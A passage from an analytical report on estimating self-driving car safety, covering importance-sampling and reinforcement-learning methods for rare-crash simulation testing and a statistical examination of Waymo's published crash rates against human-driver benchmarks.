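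The formula needs the chance of a crash after each manoeuvre, which the tester doesn't know in advance. Feng and colleagues estimated it by reinforcement learning, using a simpler driver model as a stand-in for the tested car. Rarity is a problem for this learning too, because almost all of the simulated driving ends without a crash.

### The curse of rarity and dense reinforcement learning

Liu and Feng call this problem the "curse of rarity" and describe it with a theorem. Suppose a share ρ of the training examples is safety-critical, and the corrections a network receives from all the other examples average out to zero. Leaving out the other examples then doesn't change the average correction. If critical and ordinary examples produce corrections of about equal size, leaving out the ordinary ones also reduces the variance of the correction by a factor of at least 1/ρ, which is a million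 when one example in a million is critical.

They define rarity as the logarithm of 1/ρ, so their statement that the variance grows exponentially with rarity means that it is proportional to 1/ρ. They concede that the equal-size assumption holds mainly at the start of training. Still, the theorem explains why a network learning to cause rare crashes learns so little from ordinary traffic, much as Mobileye's argument does for a network learning to avoid them.

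Dense reinforcement learning applies this idea to the vehicles around the tested car. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which training starts from dangerous situations instead of ordinary ones. The method then deletes the uneventful moments from each run and joins the critical ones, so that the signal from a crash passes directly back to the manoeuvres that led to it. If only five of a run's 200 time steps are critical, the signal passes through five steps instead of 200.

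Feng, Liu and colleagues published the original method in *Nature* in 2023. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), they tested it with a real car surrounded by virtual vehicles, on an urban test track in Ann Arbor and a highway track in Ypsilanti. The university reports that the method can cut the required test miles by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000, while its headline gives a factor of 1,000 for time and cost.

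A factor of 10,000 would reduce RAND's 275 million miles to 27,500, which one car could drive in a few months. That calculation assumes the reduction applies equally to fatal crashes and that the virtual drivers create deadly situations as often as real drivers do. Using a real car makes the braking and steering realistic, but the estimated crash rate still depends on the model of the other drivers.

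### Failures the sampler rarely produces

An unbiased method can still give a wrong answer in almost every test. Suppose a model fails once in a million runs, and half of these failures involve a cut-in while the other half involve a lorry it doesn't detect. The sampler makes cut-in failures happen in 1% of runs, all with the same weight, but leaves the lorry failures as rare as they are in normal traffic.

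A test of 10,000 runs has a 99.5% chance of including no lorry failure. In that case, the tester reports a failure rate of one in two million, with an apparent error of only 10%, although the true rate is twice as high. In the other 0.5% of tests, a lorry failure occurs with a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high. The estimate is correct when averaged over many tests, but a developer usually runs only one.

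A tester can limit the largest weights by running a tenth of the simulations in normal traffic. No situation is then more than ten times rarer in simulation than on the road, so no weight exceeds 10. This makes testers less likely to miss a danger because the sampler made it too rare, but it doesn't help them find a danger that nobody thought to make more common.

### A sampler built for a different vehicle

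Yang, Bai and colleagues show that crash-rate estimates can fail when the stand-in model drives differently from the tested car. In a 20-second overtaking scene with more than 1,400 variables, they used a sampler built from a cautious driver model to test a less cautious car, and the estimate did not converge to the car's true crash rate. Some situations were dangerous for the tested car but harmless for the cautious model, so the sampler did not prioritize them.

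An equal mix of normal, aggressive and cautious driver models solved the problem for all three tested vehicles. The researchers then adjusted the mix for each vehicle, based on 35,000 to 49,000 preliminary tests. The table gives the average number of tests needed to reduce the margin of error to 30% of the estimated crash rate.

| | Vehicle I | Vehicle II | Vehicle III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 123 million | 70 million | 157 million |
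| Equal mixture | 4.5 million | 1.9 million | 5.7 million |
| Mixture adjusted to the vehicle | 2.8 million | 1.5 million | 3.7 million |
| Speed-up from the adjusted mixture | 44 times | 46 times | 43 times |

A speed-up of about 45 would cut the 400 million runs needed to estimate a scaling exponent to about 9 million. That is still far more than the 40,000 needed in the ideal case, where 1% of runs fail and those failures have equal weights.

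The adjusted mixture misses any kind of failure that all of its driver models miss. Yang, Bai and colleagues prove that the learning converges, assuming that at least one driver model is at risk in every situation that is dangerous for the tested vehicle. Their driver models differ in how closely they follow and how hard they brake. None overlooks a pedestrian or mistakes a lorry for the sky, so no mixture of them would direct the test towards those failures.

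Testers can also correct for a mismatch after the runs. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) proposes estimating the difference between the unknown crash rate and a related quantity whose true value is known. If the two vary together from run to run, the difference varies much less than the crash result does. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that this sped up testing in overtaking scenes by a further factor of about 30. The correction reduces noise in the existing results, but it can't replace failures that never occurred in the runs.

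### Learning from weaker versions of the same model

A developer running a scaling study already has weaker models that fail more often. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used similar models, earlier versions of the one they were testing, from the same training run. They trained a network on those versions' failures to predict which starting conditions would make the final version fail, then tested the final version mostly on those conditions.

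In a racing simulator, where a failure meant hitting a wall, the method typically found a failure after 5 runs, compared with about 1,000 for random testing. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet, it took 33 runs instead of 110,000. These figures are for finding a single failure, which is easier than estimating how often failures happen. To estimate the rate, the researchers sampled starting conditions in proportion to their normal probability times the square root of their predicted failure probability, then reweighted the results.

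The method relies on early and late versions failing in similar ways. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a failure probability that is the product of two factors, one that depends only on the situation and one that depends only on the version. The final version then fails in the same situations as the early one, but less often. The sampler works equally well for both because it depends only on how dangerous situations are relative to each other.

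A scaling study can't assume that, as the model grows, every situation's failure rate falls by the same factor. That would mean rare and common failures have the same exponent, which is what the study is meant to test. If the rates fall by different factors, a sampler built from the small model becomes less and less suitable for larger ones.

The invented failure rates below, per million runs, show how this could distort a scaling curve. Failures from late braking fall by a factor of nine with each tenfold increase in data, while failures to detect an object stay constant. The sampler is based on the smallest model's most common failures and almost never produces detection failures.

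| Training data | Late braking | Undetected object | True failure rate | Rate the test reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 10D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 100D | 0.11 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.11 |

The reported failure rate follows an exact power law with an exponent of 0.95, but the true exponent is 0.70 over the first tenfold increase and 0.26 over the second. The test understates the smallest model's failure rate by 10%, which a developer might accept, but it understates the largest model's rate by a factor of ten. A sampler built from the largest model could cause the opposite error, because it could miss failures that only the smaller models have and make improvement look slower than it is.

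Even a modest error matters if it affects only some of the models. If the larger of two models was trained on ten times as much data and a test understates its failure rate by 23%, the estimated exponent will be 0.11 too high, more than the difference between exponents of 0.09 and 0.19. A safer design would build one sampler from the failures of every model in the series, include some normal traffic, and check a few of the results against long simulations that don't use the sampler.

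None of these experiments is a scaling study. O'Kelly and colleagues tested two models with different sensors. Yang, Bai and colleagues tested two differently configured versions of a standard driver model and a third model trained by reinforcement learning. Uesato's versions differ in training time but not in size. The results show that accelerated testing can work for individual models, but they don't show that one sampler can give equally reliable estimates along a whole scaling curve.

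### Traffic that doesn't match the road

Importance sampling can only reproduce the crash rate that a very long plain simulation would give. O'Kelly's and Yang's teams checked their estimates against plain runs in the same simulator, which is a good test of the sampling but doesn't show whether the simulated traffic matches real traffic. If aggressive cut-ins happen five times as often on the road as in the simulator's normal traffic, the estimated crash rate from cut-ins will be a fifth of the real one, however many runs the tester adds.

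*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) gives the example of a roundabout where one car is circulating and another is about to enter. If the simulated cars keep a different distance from each other than real cars do, the simulator can understate the crash rate and make a self-driving car look safer than it is. Liu and Feng note that dangerous behaviour by other drivers can have a probability of around one in a million, so even a tiny absolute error in the traffic model could matter.

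Feng and colleagues compared the speeds and gaps in about 20,000 km of simulated highway traffic with recorded driving and found a close match. But an average US driver would have only about a 4% chance of a police-reported crash over that distance, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often the simulated drivers do something dangerous.

Their recordings contain about 14,000 lane changes, all in daylight on dry roads. By the rule of three, a type of lane change that never appears in them could still occur as often as once in 4,700 lane changes. The simulator takes its probabilities from these recordings, so it may give such a manoeuvre a probability of zero, in which case importance sampling can't make it more common. To keep the model simple, the researchers also assumed vehicles neither brake nor accelerate while changing lanes, which excludes drivers who cut in and immediately brake.

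Some of these errors cancel out in a scaling curve. If the simulator understates every danger by the same factor, all the models' failure rates are too low by that factor and the exponent is unaffected. In practice, the factor probably differs from one danger to another. Suppose cut-ins and pedestrians each cause five failures per million runs, and ten times the data halves the cut-in failures but leaves the pedestrian ones unchanged. The true exponent is 0.12, but if the simulator makes dangerous pedestrian behaviour five times too rare, the measured exponent is 0.23.

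Only crashes on real roads can show how large these factors are. By RAND's figures, checking a simulated rate of reported crashes to within 20% would take about 51 million miles of real driving.

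## Crash records of deployed fleets

Waymo publishes the distance its driverless vehicles cover and the crashes they are in, which allows a comparison with human drivers on real roads. According to its latest figures, the fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026.

The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its vehicles drive most. It also raises the benchmark for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to the police.

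### Crashes by severity

The counts below are calculated from the percentage reduction in each kind of crash and the number of crashes avoided, both given on Waymo's page. They include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The 95% intervals do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
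| Airbag set off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The larger reduction in serious crashes is probably real. If Waymo had reduced them by only 82%, we would expect about ten, and the chance of three or fewer would be less than 1%. But the count of three could still rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only once it has the police report, and some reports arrive after publication.

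Waymo's advantage over human drivers is largest for the rarest of these outcomes. This comparison measures the level of risk, not how fast it is falling, and a serious injury, though rare, can come from a common situation.

### Crashes by type

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper covering 56.7 million miles, sorted crashes into 11 types taken from human crash databases. Waymo's page now applies the same types to the full 271.3 million miles. These are the main types for crashes with any injury.

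| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 8 | 43 | 82% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 12 | 68 | 82% |
| Secondary (following an earlier collision) | 23 | 55 | 59% |
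| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The table doesn't show which vehicle was in front, but the airbag figures would fit a pattern of other drivers running into the back of Waymo's vehicles. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo vehicle are 95% below the human rate, compared with 82% for an airbag in any vehicle. A better driving model can prevent some of these rear-end crashes by braking less abruptly, but it doesn't control the car behind.

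Waymo had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, where human drivers would have had 13. The interval runs from 68% fewer crashes than human drivers to 31% more.

These crash types are about as broad as the road-user categories in Waymo's scaling study, so they don't isolate rare scenarios. Seven pedestrian crashes are too few to divide further.

### Changes between releases

Waymo updates its figures every three months. It reported a 90% reduction in serious crashes over 127 million miles through September 2025, 92% through December, 94% through March 2026 and 95% in the latest release. Over the same period, the reduction in injury crashes only rose from 81% to 82%. Serious crashes seem to have been falling while minor ones had levelled off.

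But the number of serious crashes was three in all four releases. Each release is cumulative, so the percentage rose because the fleet kept driving without another serious crash. One more would lower the latest figure from 95% to 93%.

Subtracting the September 2025 totals from the latest ones gives two periods that don't overlap, assuming that Waymo hasn't reclassified older crashes.

| Outcome | Up to September 2025 (127.2 million miles) | October 2025 to June 2026 (144.1 million miles) | Change in rate per mile | 95% interval |
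|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0 | −100% | −100% to +114% |
| Airbag set off in any vehicle | 39 | 41 | −7% | −40% to +44% |
| Any injury | 94 | 89 | −16% | −37% to +12% |

All three intervals include no change. The serious-crash rate may have fallen almost to zero, or it may have doubled. If the two periods were equally safe, there would still be about a 10% chance of all three serious crashes falling in the first. These releases therefore can't show whether serious and minor crash rates are improving at different speeds. Two more years without a serious crash, at the current mileage, would help answer that much more than another percentage point in the headline figure.

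Dividing the crashes by type makes the problem worse. Secondary crashes with an injury rose from 8 in the first period to 15 in the second, a 65% increase per mile, but a difference that large could easily be due to chance.

The most minor crashes would provide larger counts, but counts from before and after 16 June 2025 are not directly comparable. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that federal reporting rules changed on that date. Operators no longer have to report some crashes that cause no injury and less than $1,000 of damage, but they must still report others below that limit, for example if the driverless vehicle hit something. No human benchmark follows the same rule, so Waymo stopped comparing its rate of property-damage crashes with a human rate.

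The share of Waymo's reported crashes that changed neither vehicle's speed by more than 1 mph fell from 45% to 41% between the September 2025 release and the latest one. The new rule could have caused this drop without any change in the driving.

### Fatal crashes

Waymo doesn't report a separate rate for fatal crashes because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. A quick calculation supports that decision. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 200 million miles of human driving would involve 2.4 deaths on average, with a 9% chance of none. Over 271.3 million miles, human driving would involve 3.3 deaths on average, with a 4% chance of none.

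The Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes one fatal crash involving a Waymo vehicle in the federal crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and was hit by an oncoming car that left the scene. The article doesn't make clear whether its count covers every city or only Phoenix, so there may be others. But Waymo's "serious injury or worse" category includes fatal crashes and contains only three crashes in total, so Waymo's count includes at most three fatal crashes, unless a police report is still missing.

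Nationally, an average driver is involved in a fatal crash once every 59.2 million miles, and so would be in 4.6 fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Over that distance, such a driver would have a 6% chance of being in at most one and a 33% chance of being in at most three. Waymo's record looks better than average, but even the most favourable count doesn't rule out a fatal-crash rate as high as the human one. The national figure also includes freeways and rural roads, so the rate for city streets could be quite different.

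A comparison by fault must apply the same rule to Waymo and to human drivers. The motorcyclist hit the Waymo vehicle from behind, so most people would probably not blame the software. If Waymo caused no fatal crashes, the right benchmark is the number of fatal crashes that human drivers cause. Assuming one driver is at fault in each fatal crash, human drivers cause one per 90.8 million miles. At that rate, 3.0 would be expected over Waymo's distance, and the chance of none would be 5%. Pedestrians are at fault in some fatal crashes, which lowers the benchmark and weakens the evidence. Counting all human involvements in fatal crashes but only the crashes Waymo caused would make Waymo look much safer than its record supports.

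Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviews who was at fault in 45 of the fleet's worst crashes from the months before mid-2025. In the clearest case against Waymo, a car in Austin lost a front wheel, which more training data would not have prevented, and the passenger suffered a minor injury.

Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations show that the software can avoid fatal mistakes that people make, but they can't include mistakes that only a machine would make, because each one starts from a human crash.

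### Stopped school buses

On its safety page, Waymo answers the question of whether its vehicles can handle every challenging situation a person might meet. It says its fleet is large enough to regularly encounter pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars and drivers running red lights, and that its crash rate couldn't be so low if the vehicles failed in many of these situations. The argument is fair for dangers that come up often and cause crashes when a vehicle handles them wrong, but it doesn't cover a failure that usually ends without a collision.

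Waymo recalled its driving software in December 2025 after its vehicles had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin. Drivers have to stop for these buses because children may cross the road in front of them, but a vehicle that drives past usually hits nobody. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, so it doesn't count illegal passes without contact.

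Such a problem could be large without affecting the average. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a vehicle meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, illegally passes one of every 100 it meets and injures a child in one of every 1,000 illegal passes. Over 271.3 million miles, the fleet would illegally pass about 270 buses. The expected number of injured children would be 0.27, so there would be a 76% chance that none were hurt. If one child were hurt, Waymo's total would rise from 183 injury crashes to 184.

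Illegally passing stopped buses is the kind of recurring failure that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua object to, and its rate is much easier to measure than a crash rate. If a fleet driving 50 million miles a quarter encountered one stopped bus per 10,000 miles, it would encounter about 5,000 each quarter. If it passed none of them illegally, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about one in 1,700. Publishing encounters and violations for each software version would show how the failure rate in each scenario changes, without anyone having to be hurt.

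Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. There is good reason to agree, since crash data leave out failures that don't cause a collision, but this doesn't make the crash comparison itself wrong.

### Disputes about the human benchmark

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), whose chief research officer is quoted on Waymo's page as a "safety research partner". For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS researchers read federal reports of 736 crashes involving self-driving vehicles on public roads and judged that 22% were serious enough for an ordinary person to call the police. Waymo's driverless vehicles had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, compared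 with 4.06 for human drivers.

Based on the 64 crashes, the interval around the 68% reduction is roughly 60% to 76%. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports an 81% reduction in crashes with injuries, which is very close to Waymo's own figure.

The results for individual cities agree less well. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, it found a rate 4% higher than that of human drivers. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Part of the gap there must come from Waymo's figure covering only injury crashes, while IIHS's covers all police-reportable ones. Waymo also notes that police data in California omit many crashes that only damage property, which would make human drivers there look safer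 than they are. But Los Angeles is in California too, so that can't be the whole explanation. Waymo's adjustment for neighbourhoods may also contribute, since central San Francisco has far more crashes per mile than quieter areas.

The human baseline for crash rates is hard to set because people don't report all their crashes and the rate varies from place to place, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher, describes Waymo as the best of the companies doing this kind of work. Waymo's correction for unreported injury crashes raises the human rate by nearly half (1/0.68 = 1.47). Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious or airbag crashes, although it thinks human drivers under-report those too.

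Another objection is that Waymo's vehicles sometimes drive with nobody inside, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to people outside the vehicle, and that airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes did, so empty vehicles probably explain little of the reduction.

The average driver may also be too easy a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. Waymo answers that comparing its cars with the average shows their effect on road safety as it is now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, a comparison that accounts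 for old cars but not for drunk drivers.

Quartz (2026) also reports that the fleet drives only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison therefore doesn't extend to rural or unmapped roads.

These disputes are about the size of Waymo's advantage more than its existence. The benchmark would have to overstate the human rate of serious crashes more than sixfold for the true human rate to fall within the interval for Waymo's rate. The disputes matter much more for a trend over time, because Waymo's injury rate differed by 16% between the two periods, while a debatable correction to the benchmark changes the human rate by 47%.

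Other fleets can't yet add to this evidence. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving vehicles from Zoox, another robotaxi company, but it couldn't calculate crash rates because it had no comparable mileage for either.

### What changes besides the model

The raw trend in Waymo's injury crash rate can be misleading. The earliest comparison, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.14 million driverless miles, up to October 2023. The latest cumulative rate is 0.67. Taken literally, this increase would mean Waymo's vehicles have become over 60% more likely to be in an injury crash.

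There are at least three better explanations. The early rate comes from only three crashes, and its interval runs from 0.09 to 1.23. In October 2024, Waymo began to count injuries of unknown severity, which it had left out before. The fleet has also moved into different places. The human benchmark for its driving has risen from 2.80 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, partly because Waymo changed how it adjusts for location.

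Location also affects the more recent decline. The human benchmark implied by Waymo's figures fell by about 9% between the two periods, from 3.97 to 3.60 injury crashes per million miles, which suggests that the fleet was driving on somewhat easier streets. Relative to that benchmark, Waymo's injury rate fell by 8% rather than 16%.

An operator can also reduce its exposure to a rare scenario. According to the Arizona Daily Star, Waymo stopped driving on freeways in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 while it fixed how its vehicles deal with construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo crashes in Phoenix related to freeway construction, so the crash record had not revealed this weakness either. A pause like this can lower the risk immediately, but it doesn't improve how the model handles construction sites.

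Human help makes it especially hard to measure how well a driving network handles rare situations. When a Waymo vehicle meets a challenging or uncommon situation, it can request more information from a remote worker. The crash record therefore reflects the combined performance of the network, the remote staff and the rest of the system, and the staff are most likely to be involved in the scenes where a larger model might make a difference.

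Sensors, maps and hand-written safety rules can also change from one release to the next. Waymo pools all its software and hardware versions in one crash rate, because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. It points out that studies of automatic emergency braking also pool data from several manufacturers. Pooling makes sense for finding out whether the service prevents crashes, but a scaling curve needs a separate crash rate for each model, along with the model's size and amount of training data. Waymo's public downloads cover miles, crashes, locations and benchmarks, but not model sizes or training data.

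Even with those figures, the crash counts would severely limit any estimate of the scaling exponent. Suppose the software in the second period had been trained on ten times as much data as in the first, and nothing else had changed. The exponent for injury crashes would be 0.08 ± 0.13, which is compatible with both no improvement and the 0.19 that Li Auto measured for open-loop error. For serious crashes, the estimate would depend entirely on how the analyst handled the count of zero.

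As in simulated tests, reliably detecting that a new version has halved the crash rate takes about 47 crashes with the old version. At Waymo's current rate of serious crashes, the old version alone would have to drive about 4.3 billion miles to reach that number, or 21 years of driving at the fleet's mileage in the second quarter of 2026. For injury crashes, it would have to drive only about 70 million miles, or roughly four months.
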